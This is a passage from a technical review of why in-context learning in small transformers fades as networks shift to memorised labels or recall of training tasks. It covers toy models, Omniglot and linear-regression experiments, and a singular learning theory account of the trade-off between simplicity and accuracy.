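$$E_{\text{ICL}} = \lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2,$$

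$$E_{\text{CIWL}} = \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2.$$

The starred vectors are fixed targets, and the vectors without stars are what the model learns:

- $a$ stands for the first layer's contribution to ICL, the previous-token heads.
- $d$ stands for the first layer's contribution to CIWL, the heads that attend to their own position.
- $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, which both strategies use. They can be read as matching and copying.

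The product $a \otimes b \otimes c$ is the array of all the numbers $a_i b_j c_k$. If any of the three vectors is zero, the whole array is zero, so the product models a circuit that needs all of its parts. The product also causes the plateau, because the pull of $E_{\text{ICL}}$ on $a$ towards its target is proportional to $(b \cdot b^*)(c \cdot c^*)$. This pull is weak until $b$ and $c$ are roughly right, and the same holds for the other vectors.

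The loss multiplies the two errors because either strategy can solve the task. The constant $\mu$ gives CIWL its long-run advantage, because perfect CIWL makes the first term of the loss zero, while perfect ICL without CIWL still leaves a loss of $\mu$ times the CIWL error. The last term, with strength $\alpha$, penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time. It represents the conflict in the first layer, where a head can't give all its attention to both the previous position and its own.

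ICL has to be the faster of the two, so the team made $d$ longer than $a$, with 160 entries to 20. They scaled the errors by array size, which makes the longer vector learn more slowly. The vectors $b$ and $c$ also had 20 entries each, and $\mu$ and $\alpha$ were both 0.1.

The rise and fall of $a$ are easiest to follow once $b$ and $c$ have reached their targets. Suppose also that every target vector has length one. Apart from constants that set the speed of each vector, gradient descent then gives

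$$\dot a \propto E_{\text{CIWL}}\,(a^* - a) - \alpha \lVert d\rVert^2 a,$$

$$\dot d \propto (E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu)\,(d^* - d) - \alpha \lVert a\rVert^2 d,$$

where the dots denote change over training. In each equation, the first term pulls the vector towards its target and the second shrinks it towards zero.

Early on, $d$ is far from its target and $E_{\text{CIWL}}$ is large, so $a$ moves quickly towards $a^*$, which is the rise of ICL. As $a$ approaches its target, $E_{\text{ICL}}$ falls to nearly zero, and only $\mu$ still pulls $d$ towards $d^*$. When $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are equal, that pull balances the competition when $d$ is halfway to its target.

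The balance doesn't last, because even a half-formed $d$ weakens $a$. When $d$ is half-formed, $E_{\text{CIWL}}$ has fallen to 0.25, and the competition reduces $a$ to about 91% of its target. The smaller $a$ raises $E_{\text{ICL}}$, which pulls $d$ harder towards its target, and also competes less with $d$. So $d$ grows and weakens $a$ further, which lets $d$ grow further still. When $d$ reaches $d^*$, $E_{\text{CIWL}}$ is zero, so nothing pulls $a$ towards its target and the competition term returns it to zero.

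If $\mu$ is zero, the outcome reverses and ICL is permanent. Once $a$ reaches its target, $E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu$ is zero, so nothing pulls $d$ towards $d^*$ and the competition term eliminates $d$.

In the team's simulations of the full model with $\mu$ at 0.1, the ICL error dropped sharply after a plateau and later climbed back. The pattern was similar across 12 random starts, though in some of them the vectors never left the plateau. CIWL also briefly got worse just as ICL was nearly complete, then improved again, which the team had not designed into the model. When they rechecked the loss curves of the real transformer, they found a similar bump. They suggest that the growth of ICL temporarily pushes CIWL back, which is what the competition term does to $d$ as $a$ grows.

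This match is encouraging, but the team built much of the result into the model. They chose $\mu$ to be positive and $d$ to be slow, so the model shows that these assumptions are sufficient for transience but can't show that they hold in a transformer. The model also seems to overstate how much CIWL depends on ICL. In the model, the two strategies share $b$ and $c$, so once these are learned for one, the other can use them too. Removing ICL should therefore delay CIWL, but blocking ICL in the transformer had little effect on CIWL's timing. This may be because CIWL doesn't need three parts to develop together, since a one-layer network can learn it.

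### Making ICL last

If the model is right, ICL should persist if it develops first and eventually performs as well as CIWL. It already develops first on ordinary training sequences. According to Singh and colleagues, it is still at a disadvantage because it has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, and that drawing varies from one sequence to the next. CIWL matches the query with a label that never changes.

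This was the reason for putting exact copies of the query in the context, which corresponds to reducing $\mu$ to zero. In the two-layer network, the Flip score then rose towards 100% and stayed there, whereas it had fallen to zero on the original data. In the 12-layer setup, it showed no sign of falling over about 400 million sequences, though the comparison network still had some ICL at that point.

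Bratulić and colleagues trained a network with three layers and one head per layer. Exact copies made a previous-token head and ICL emerge, but ICL later faded anyway. As it faded, first-layer attention from labels to the preceding images declined slightly, and second-layer attention from the query to the correct label also dropped.

A difference in the data may explain this. In their experiments, a tenth of the training sequences contained no example of the query's class. ICL can't solve those sequences however well it matches, so stored labels keep an advantage and $\mu$ in effect stays above zero. They also used a different architecture and trained the image encoder from scratch, so this explanation needs a direct test.

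In the same study, Bratulić and colleagues also shifted the balance toward ICL by making stored labels less reliable. They gave the query's class a random wrong label in 20% of sequences. If the context included examples of that class, those examples got the same wrong label, so copying from the context still worked. With this noise, ICL emerged in networks trained on only 200 classes, which otherwise showed none.

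Exact copies are common in ordinary text, because a repeated word usually appears as the same token each time. Bratulić and colleagues counted repeated phrases in 50 million tokens from each of three text collections and found many within stretches of 2,048 tokens. They argue that this repetition makes ICL stable in language models, but they didn't test the claim by changing a language model's training data, so it remains a hypothesis. The fading that Singh and colleagues saw with LLaMA's token embeddings is at most weak evidence against it, because an example from the query's class in that experiment was usually a related token, not a copy.

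### How far the result reaches

The conversion is well established for one small network and much less certain elsewhere. In the two-layer setup, changing the random seeds altered the timing but not the overall pattern. The method of encoding position mattered more. Singh and colleagues saw ICL when the network learned its own representation of each position in the sequence, but not with two other common encodings. They suspect that previous-token heads are harder to learn with those two encodings in such a small network, since larger networks don't have this problem.

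Whether ICL appeared also depended on the data. With 1,600 classes of 20 drawings each, ICL appeared but never prevailed over CIWL on the Flip test. With five drawings per class, it didn't appear at all. The team attributes this to CIWL forming too quickly, which agrees with the results from the CIWL-only run, but they didn't examine the circuits inside these networks to check.

The lack of MLPs is probably the biggest difference between this network and the ones in which the fading was first seen. Without MLPs, the network has to store labels in its attention layers and embeddings, so it is more likely to reuse attention heads. When the team added MLPs, the curves in the main setting were similar, but smaller datasets led to noticeably more pure IWL. In the 12-layer networks of 2023, weight decay on the MLPs prolonged ICL, which suggests that those networks stored labels partly in the MLPs.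 Their induction heads might therefore have lost influence to a separate pathway instead of becoming part of the new one. Swapping weights, as the team did in the two-layer network, could distinguish these possibilities, but the team has published only behavioural tests of the 12-layer setup.

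## Why memorisation sometimes comes second and sometimes first

The networks that Singh and colleagues studied first used in-context learning (ICL) and later relied on stored labels instead. On other tasks the order is reversed. Several theories explain both orders by how quickly a network can learn each strategy and how low a loss each strategy can eventually reach. A strategy that is quick to learn but less accurate in the long run should appear early and then be replaced.

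### A race between memorising and copying

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a transformer with one attention layer and an MLP on $K$ random vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence contained 100 labelled vectors followed by a query, which was a copy of one of them. Each label was in the same token as its vector, so a single attention layer could find the vector that matched the query and copy its label, which is in-context learning (ICL). The network acquired ICL when $K$ was far above about 10,000, but when $K$ was far below that, it only memorised the labels, which is in-weights learning (IWL).

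The obvious explanation is that the network runs out of room for labels. To test this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model in which the MLP and the attention layer contribute separately to the output:

$$z = \phi(x) + w\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\ell_j, \qquad a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j(\beta\, x_j \cdot x).$$

A positive $z$ favours the label +1. The term $\phi(x)$ is the MLP's response to the query $x$, and $\ell_j$ is the label of the $j$-th of $N$ context vectors. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply attention picks out the match, and $w$ sets how much the copied label counts. ICL needs both to grow. Early in training, they follow

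$$\dot w = \frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\big), \qquad \dot\beta = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1. As the MLP memorises, $c_1$ falls from about one half towards zero, and ICL grows more slowly. The two parts share no weights in this model, but they still compete because each can only learn from the loss that the other leaves, so ICL never forms if memorisation finishes first.

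In the model, the time ICL needs is proportional to the context length $N$. When Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs separately, the time needed to memorise $K$ vectors grew as about $K^{0.7}$. The threshold, the number of vectors at which the two times are equal, should therefore grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$, so doubling the context length should raise it about 2.7 times. The exponent measured in the original transformer was 1.41. The MLPs could also memorise 50,000 vectors, five times the threshold, so limited capacity can't be what favoured ICL.

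Near the threshold, chance affects whether ICL forms, because the time it takes to form depends exponentially on the initial value of $\beta$. In about 250 runs there, ICL mostly either formed early or didn't form at all. Small label imbalances in the data also help ICL form. A random context usually has slightly more of one label, and the query's label is a little more likely to be that one, which weakly pushes $w$ in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy forced every context to contain 50 of each label, ICL failed to form in many more runs.

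Musat and colleagues derived a similar effect for a full induction circuit. In their two-layer attention-only transformer, storing the usual associations required growth along one direction in the space of weights, while the induction circuit required growth along three. The stored associations formed first. They proved that, once these are in place and the vocabulary is large, the gradient reaching the induction circuit shrinks to the fraction

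$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v,$$

where $f_r$ is the share of queries that involve rare tokens and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining queries whose answer differs from the usual one. If both are 10%, for example, the induction circuit receives 19% of its normal gradient. It forms late, but it does form, because stored associations can't answer those queries.

### Why ICL can win the race and still fade

If ICL forms first, it leaves little loss, and memorisation becomes very slow. It doesn't stop, though. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, what happens next depends on regularisation. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on $w$, the loss after ICL has formed is approximately

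$$L \approx c_3\,e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2,$$

where $c_3$ starts near 1 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. The best value of $w$ satisfies $c_3 e^{-w} = \lambda w$. The following values, calculated for $\lambda = 0.001$, illustrate the decline:

| $c_3$ | Best $w$ | Probability of the right label from attention alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 52% |

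Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing slowly and ICL is permanent. As the model predicts, ICL faded in the one-layer transformer when Nguyen and Reddy regularised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP. The model also predicts a curve relating the loss on an ICL test to the loss on an IWL test at every moment after ICL forms, and the runs with transient ICL followed it closely.

In the Omniglot experiments of 2023, an L2 penalty on the whole network made ICL last longer, which seems to show the opposite. But a global penalty also makes labels harder to store, and weight decay on the attention layers alone didn't prolong ICL. Nguyen and Reddy say only that the effects of a global penalty on different sub-circuits are hard to disentangle. Their model doesn't predict which effect will be larger in a given network.

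### When capacity does matter

Nguyen and Reddy's network always had room to memorise, but Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task in which the network eventually ran out of room. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, which are random processes, here with ten states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can estimate a chain's transition probabilities from the sequence it is given, which works for any chain. It can also identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities, which needs less context but fails on new chains.

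After an initial stage of simple counting, what the networks learned next depended on the number of chains, $K$. With fewer than about 94 chains, they memorised and never learned the general method. With more, they learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorisation. Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last indefinitely above roughly 7,000 chains. They extrapolated this threshold from how steeply the delay before memorisation grew with $K$, and a second estimate gave about 5,000.

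They tested the cause of the lower threshold by changing how fast the network learns each strategy. Scaling down the gradient on previous-token attention, which slows learning of the general method, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold about tenfold. The gradient change left the architecture as it was, so its effect is good evidence that learning speed sets the lower threshold.

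The upper limit seems to depend on capacity. In a stripped-down version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that makes the final prediction lowered the corresponding limit tenfold. As the number of tasks grows, the outcome changes from memorisation alone to a transient general method, and then to a permanent one.

### When stored labels become more accurate

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the order by accuracy on each input. Their model combines two predictors:

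$$f(\tilde x) = \alpha(\tilde x)\,g(x) + \big(1-\alpha(\tilde x)\big)\,h(\tilde x).$$

The stored predictor $g$ uses only the query $x$. The context predictor $h$ averages the labels in the full input $\tilde x$, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. A gate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, chooses between them separately for each input.

After $N_x$ training examples with the query $x$, the loss of a good stored predictor exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

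$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x},$$

where $C$ is the number of labels. This excess shrinks to zero. The context predictor's loss doesn't, because some weight always falls on examples with the wrong label. If $k$ of the $L$ context labels are wrong, its loss is at least

$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k+(L-k)\,e^{2\sqrt{B}}} + \epsilon(C-1),$$

where $B$ limits how sharply the predictor can tell examples apart and $\epsilon$ is a small probability that it gives to every label.

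For example, one of their settings has ten labels and eight context examples, one of them wrong, with $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, and the usual label for the query is right 99.9% of the time. The bounds put the context predictor's loss between 0.028 and 0.14. To leading order, the stored predictor's loss is about 0.22 after 100 examples, 0.041 after 1,000 and 0.014 after 10,000. The context predictor therefore has the lower loss while the class is rare, until the network has seen the class often enough for the stored predictor to do better.

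A real network doesn't have these errors in advance. Bryan Chan and colleagues proved that a gate trained on the running losses of the two predictors does almost as well. Its total loss exceeds that of the best stored predictor by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of training examples, so the average excess per example goes to zero.

In the Omniglot experiments, 20 common characters made up 90% of the queries and 1,603 rare ones made up the rest. The transformer never showed in-context learning (ICL) on the common characters, but on the rare ones ICL appeared and then faded. It took about 100,000 training steps for each rare character to appear 200 times, but only about 200 steps for each common one. ICL on the common characters may not have had time to form before the network memorised their labels.

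In the model, whether noisy labels favour ICL also depends on whether the context and the answer share the same errors. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the labels in the context and in the answer are each wrong with probability $p$, independently. Copying then errs with probability $2p(1-p)$, and recalling a stored label errs with probability $p$. When $p$ is 0.1, these rates are 18% and 10%. If the context and the answer always share the same error, copying is never wrong. ICL emerged when Bratulić and colleagues used shared errors.

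Accuracy doesn't explain every result. With very noisy Omniglot images, the transformer lost ICL even though a comparison network trained to use stored labels never became more accurate than one trained on useful contexts. The theory also doesn't clearly predict what happens when both strategies can reach perfect accuracy. In such cases, ICL persisted through millions of training steps on a synthetic task but weakened on Omniglot.

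### A test on a language model

Bryan Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. Four of the people had real names and home cities, and four had invented ones. The fine-tuned model answered six of the eight questions correctly, while the original model answered none.

The team then put a conflicting statement before each question, such as that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an invented city. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times, and the fine-tuned model did so four times. The fine-tuned model's other answers were the memorised city twice, including Kingston for Kaitlyn, and the invented words "Kxxh" and "Kjee". The probability of the memorised answer rose in all eight cases.

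This shows that a little memorisation can override the context in a language model, but it's weak evidence that ICL is transient in language models. The test used eight prompts, and the outcome varied with their wording. With Toronto as the conflicting city, for example, the model nearly always followed the context. The results for the two invented words also suggest that fine-tuning may have disturbed copying itself, apart from any competition with stored answers. Finally, ICL declined here because the training data changed, whereas in the Omniglot networks it declined within a single run on the same data.

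### Tasks in which memorisation comes first

In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025; ICLR 2026), Ku, Griffiths and Chan produced both orders with the same four-layer transformer. They compare the disappearance of in-context learning (ICL) to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that first appears in response to the environment becomes inherited. In Conrad Waddington's experiments, heat shock caused some fruit flies to develop wings without a cross-vein. After he bred from these flies for generations, the trait appeared without the heat. ICL corresponds to the response to heat, and in-weights learning (IWL) to the inherited trait. Ku and colleagues compare only what the strategies do and don't claim that the mechanisms are alike.

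In one Omniglot task, each of 1,623 characters had one of two labels, and the network saw two labelled examples before the query, one of them from the query's class. When the labels never changed, the network relied on the examples at first and gradually shifted to labels it had memorised.

In their other task, the network saw ten points on a sine wave and had to predict another point. The wave's height and phase drifted from one training step to the next. The network showed transient IWL, first relying on its weights and only later developing a strong preference for the context, especially when the points were accurate. However, the measure compares the error against the answer implied by the context with the error against the answer implied by training, so it only shows which strategy prevails when the two conflict. The network may still have retained what it had stored.

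Ku and colleagues explain the two orders by the cost of learning each strategy. In Omniglot, IWL means memorising 1,623 labels, while ICL needs only a matching rule. For the sine waves, a single curve is easy to store, while ICL means carrying out a regression inside the network. They measured the cost by prequential code length, the total loss that a learner accumulates when it has to predict each answer before training on it:

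$$L(D) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P\big(y_t \mid x_t;\, \theta_{t-1}\big).$$

Suppose a learner has to predict 1,000 answers that are each either 0 or 1. If it guesses on the first 100 and then gives the right answer a probability of 99%, it accumulates a loss of about 78. If it guesses on the first 500 before improving to the same level, it accumulates about 352. The measure is therefore lower for faster learners, even when they end up equally good.

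To measure each strategy separately, the team trained networks on data that strongly favoured one of them. For ICL, the labels or waves changed completely at every step but the examples were accurate. For IWL, the labels or waves never changed but the examples were unreliable. ICL had a lower total loss on Omniglot, while IWL had a lower total loss on the sine waves, where the team added up squared errors instead. This matches the order in which the two strategies appeared on each task.

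Two tasks are limited evidence, so Ku and colleagues tested the effect of memorisation time more directly by reducing the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100. If the time needed to see $n$ characters grows as $n \ln n$, the smaller set takes about a twenty-sixth as long. The network trained on all the characters relied mainly on ICL throughout, whereas the one trained on 100 relied strongly on IWL at first and later switched to ICL.

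This is good evidence that how hard each strategy is to learn determines which comes first. The later results are harder to interpret. In this experiment, 5% of the context labels were wrong, and each character's true label flipped about once every 2,000 steps on average. The model therefore had to keep updating its stored labels, and the falling learning rate probably made this harder. Nguyen and Reddy's equations also give a reason to expect late ICL here. If memorisation can never be complete, $c_1$ stays above zero and ICL keeps growing, however slowly.

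Measuring each strategy's code length separately can also mislead, because a measurement on ICL-only data would miss any help ICL gets from the other strategy, such as the help it received in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network.

### Different predictions and missing circuits

These theories often predict the same order, but some experiments could distinguish them. If stored labels are slightly more accurate than the context and nothing penalises the attention weights, ICL should last in Nguyen and Reddy's model. In Bryan Chan and colleagues' gate model, it should still fade on every input where stored labels have the lower loss. Only Nguyen and Reddy predict how the threshold grows with context length, and only the gate model shows how correlation between label errors affects which strategy prevails in the long run. Ku and colleagues predict that making one strategy easier to learn can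 change which comes first, even if it leaves both strategies' final accuracies unchanged.

None of these three theories identifies what happens inside a trained transformer. Nguyen and Reddy assume separate sub-circuits, which rules out the sharing seen in the two-layer Omniglot network. Bryan Chan and colleagues explicitly don't address how transformers learn ICL circuits, and no one has found their gate in a transformer. Ku and colleagues measure preference with a conflict test, which can't distinguish pure IWL from a hybrid such as context-constrained in-weights learning. An explanation based only on induction heads would also be too narrow, because *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports transience in a one-layer transformer that never forms them.

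Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by ablating one connection at a time. The generalising circuit uses a previous-token head followed by an induction head. In the memorising circuit, the first layer also attends to the previous state, but the second layer averages information from the whole sequence into a summary of which chain produced it. When they replaced that summary with one from a sequence produced by another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain.

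In the Markov-chain networks, attention therefore changes mainly in the second layer, whereas in the two-layer Omniglot network it changed mainly in the first. From speed and accuracy, we can predict that memory will come second in both cases, but not which layer will change. We would need to swap weights between checkpoints to establish whether the first layer of the Markov-chain networks carries over.

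## General regression replaced by recall of the training tasks

Researchers had to infer the strategy of the Omniglot networks from specially built test sequences, but in linear regression they can compare a network's predictions with two formulas, one for an ideal general method and one for ideal recall of the training tasks. Transformers trained on a moderate number of regression tasks first behave like the general method and later shift towards recall. The leading explanation is that the general method is simpler, recall is more accurate, and accuracy matters more as training goes on.

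### The two ideal predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, set up the experiment that later studies use. Each task is a vector $w$, in most runs a list of eight numbers. A sequence contains 16 pairs produced by one task,

$$y_k = w \cdot x_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $x_k$ is a random input and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The network has to predict each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the pairs before it. Before training, the team draws $M$ task vectors from a Gaussian distribution, and every training sequence uses one of them. The number $M$ is the task diversity. Inputs and noise are new in every sequence, so the network can memorise tasks but gains nothing from memorising sequences.

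The lowest possible loss on the training tasks comes from the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE. It estimates the task as

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i}, \qquad p_i = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

This is an average of the $M$ training tasks, with more weight on those that fit the pairs seen so far. For tasks drawn afresh from the Gaussian distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression,

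$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs and $y$ lists their targets. Ridge regression fits a line by least squares while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero. Both methods then predict $\hat w \cdot x_k$.

Suppose that tasks are single slopes, that the training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and that $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. If every input is 1 and the noise happens to be zero, the estimates are:

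| True slope | Pairs seen | Ridge estimate | dMMSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training task) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| 1 (training task) | 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 (new task) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 (new task) | 4 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

On a training task, dMMSE is nearly right after one pair. On the new task, dMMSE puts more weight on a wrong answer as it receives more pairs, while ridge approaches the right one.

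Both predictors use the context, so both count as in-context learning (ICL). A network that behaves like dMMSE has stored the tasks in its weights, but it still needs the context to identify which one applies. The memorising networks in the Markov-chain experiments did the same.

For any finite $M$, dMMSE has a lower expected loss on the training tasks than ridge. The gap shrinks as $M$ grows, because the tasks cover the Gaussian distribution more densely. Training therefore always favors moving from ridge to dMMSE, but only weakly when $M$ is large.

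### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues first compared networks at the end of training. Their main network had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it matched dMMSE and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks it moved towards ridge, and it needed far fewer tasks to do so than dMMSE does.

More sequences per task made the network less like ridge when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, they made it more like ridge, even though dMMSE would still have given a lower training loss.

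Imprecise recall of the training tasks doesn't account for the transformer's performance. To test whether the network stores the tasks but can't keep so many of them apart, the team blurred dMMSE by replacing each stored task with a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the blurred predictor.

The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, about doubling in 16 dimensions and quadrupling in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially with dimension, so the network needs far fewer tasks than dMMSE does to perform well on new ones. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the regression networks less accurate. The lower threshold fits with the finding that L2 regularisation prolonged ICL in the Omniglot networks. Greater width or depth raised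 the threshold in a smaller, four-layer network, but greater width had no effect in the eight-layer network.

### Ridge regression as a passing stage

The team also followed the four-layer network through training. When the number of training tasks $M$ was below the network's threshold of roughly 3,000, the distance between its predictions and those of ridge regression fell to a minimum and then rose. The minimum came later when there were more tasks, at a step roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$. Raventós and colleagues used this turning point to check whether the threshold was only a sign of too little training, and didn't present it as a finding about lost abilities.

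Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) observed this replacement in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* and named it "forgetting". They trained a separate transformer for each number of training tasks, doubling from 2 to $2^{20}$. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the error on new tasks fell to the level of ridge and then rose again, and the network ended training somewhere between ridge and dMMSE. With fewer tasks, it never fully generalised. With 4,096 or more, it generalised and kept doing so. The range where the final networks matched neither formula was exactly the range where forgetting occurred, which suggests that training stopped partway through the change. Someone who examined only the last checkpoint could mistake such a network for one that had stabilised between the two formulas.

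Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) examined the change in more detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million parameters, for 150,000 steps on sets of 1 to $2^{15}$ tasks, and also on an unlimited supply of tasks. All the runs started from the same random weights. The task sets were nested, so every network trained on the first task and the team could compare all of them on it.

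| Number of tasks | Error on new tasks during training |
|---|---|
| 6 or 8 | dips slightly, then rises |
| 16 to 128 | falls towards ridge, then rises to the level of dMMSE |
| 182 or 256 | falls towards ridge, then rises partway |
| 362 or more | falls to the level of ridge and stays there |

Error was lowest after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks and after 14,700 steps with 128. The threshold is far lower than in the eight-layer network of Raventós and colleagues, but the two networks differ in depth, width, noise level and training schedule, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable.

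These networks were trained without weight decay, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model ICL fades only under regularisation, because ICL can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by copying an exact match. Ridge regression can't match the loss of dMMSE on a finite set of tasks, so here, as in Bryan Chan and colleagues' gate model, a difference in accuracy is enough to displace the general method.

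Error on new tasks can't show whether the network also changes its behaviour on the tasks it trains on. Carroll and colleagues therefore recorded every checkpoint's predictions on 512 sequences from the shared task, which gave 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. They then applied principal component analysis to the checkpoints of all the runs together, to find the directions along which the predictions vary most. The second direction separated ridge from dMMSE, although they hadn't included either formula in the analysis. On the resulting plot, networks trained on few tasks went straight to dMMSE. With more tasks, the paths bent further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE, and above the threshold they went to ridge and stayed there.

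Such plots need care because even a random walk produces smooth curves with turning points when analysed this way. The first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and the shapes changed when the team spaced the checkpoints differently. Carroll and colleagues trust the bends because the bends coincide with turning points in the error on new tasks. The predictions after two to four pairs contributed most to the second direction, which makes sense because dMMSE can already identify a training task from that many pairs, while ridge has too few to determine eight numbers.

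### Why a simpler solution can come first

Panwar and colleagues suggested that networks find ridge first because it is simpler. The lower loss of dMMSE could explain why they later leave ridge, but neither idea alone explains both steps. Carroll and colleagues combine the two using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks.

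The theory is about Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. Imagine giving every possible setting of the weights a probability, based on a prior $\varphi$ and on how well those weights predict $n$ training samples. The probability of a region $U$ of weight space is then proportional to

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $w$ now stands for the network's weights and $L_n$ for the average loss, measured as a negative log likelihood. A region can do well because its best weights have a very low loss, or because it contains a large volume of weights that are almost as good as the best.

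To see how volume matters, suppose that the loss near the best weights is

$$L + \tfrac12(u_1^2 + \dots + u_k^2),$$

so that it rises in $k$ directions and is flat in all the others. Each of the $k$ directions multiplies the integral by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, because more data leave a narrower range of good values. Taking the negative logarithm gives $nL + \tfrac{k}{2}\log n$, plus terms that don't grow with $n$. Flat directions cost nothing. The general result, which covers more complicated shapes, is

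$$-\log Z_n(U) \approx nL + \lambda\log n.$$

The left-hand side is called the free energy, and lower values mean higher probability. The number $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which is $k/2$ in the simple case. It works like a count of effective parameters, meaning those the solution depends on.

The two costs grow at different rates. Suppose that ridge has a loss 0.01 higher than dMMSE, but that its local learning coefficient is 100 lower. The comparison is then between $0.01n$ and $100\log n$:

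| Samples $n$ | Extra cost of ridge (loss) | Extra cost of dMMSE (complexity) | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 921 | ridge |
| 117,000 | 1,170 | 1,167 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,382 | dMMSE |

The posterior therefore favours the simpler solution until about 117,000 samples and the more accurate one afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues use this to explain the effect of task diversity. With very few tasks, dMMSE should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so nothing favors ridge. With an intermediate number of tasks, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, and the network approaches ridge first. With many tasks, the difference in loss is so small and the difference in complexity so large that the network switches from ridge to dMMSE very late.

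### Measuring the complexity of a trained network

To test this, the team needed values for $\lambda$. They estimated it by moving the trained weights around at random while holding them near their original values $w^*$, and recording how much the loss rose on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The factor $n\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss. In the simple case above, each of the $k$ directions raises the average loss by $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is $k/2$, which is the correct value.

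The results partly support the explanation. Among networks that ended at dMMSE, $\hat\lambda$ increased with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge at around the number where transience began. The loss gap between the two ideal predictors also shrank with more tasks, as expected.

Above 32 tasks, however, $\hat\lambda$ stopped increasing, although each further task should presumably add to the complexity of a network that stores every task. Carroll and colleagues suspect these networks only approximated dMMSE. The estimates are also uncertain, because the sampling hadn't fully converged for some of the networks with few tasks.

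The team then tested more directly whether complexity rises at the switch by estimating it throughout training. For some of the lower intermediate task diversities, $\hat\lambda$ spiked at about the time the network started to leave ridge. For the higher ones, the spike was weaker or absent. The estimates were falling in all the networks around that time, including the one with unlimited tasks, which may have hidden a rise. The evidence for growing complexity is therefore good at the task diversities where transience begins, but weak close to the threshold, where it matters most for the theory.

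### A formula with three fitted parameters

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues turned the same trade-off into a formula for a network's predictions at any point in training. They tested it on three tasks:

- In linear regression, the two solutions are again ridge and dMMSE.
- In "balls and urns", each sequence consists of balls drawn from one of $M$ urns, and each urn has its own mix of colours. The memorising solution works out which training urn is likely. The generalising solution counts each colour in the sequence and adds one to every count. If 5 of 12 balls are red and there are eight colours, it gives red a probability of 6/20, or 30%.
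- In classification, a noisy copy of an item has to receive that item's label. The memorising solution recalls the label and ignores the context, while the generalising solution copies the label from the most similar items in the context.

The formula treats the network's output as a mixture,

$$f = \sigma(\eta)\,f_{\text{mem}} + \big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,f_{\text{gen}},$$

where $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ turns log-odds into a probability. After $N$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

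$$\eta(N,M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

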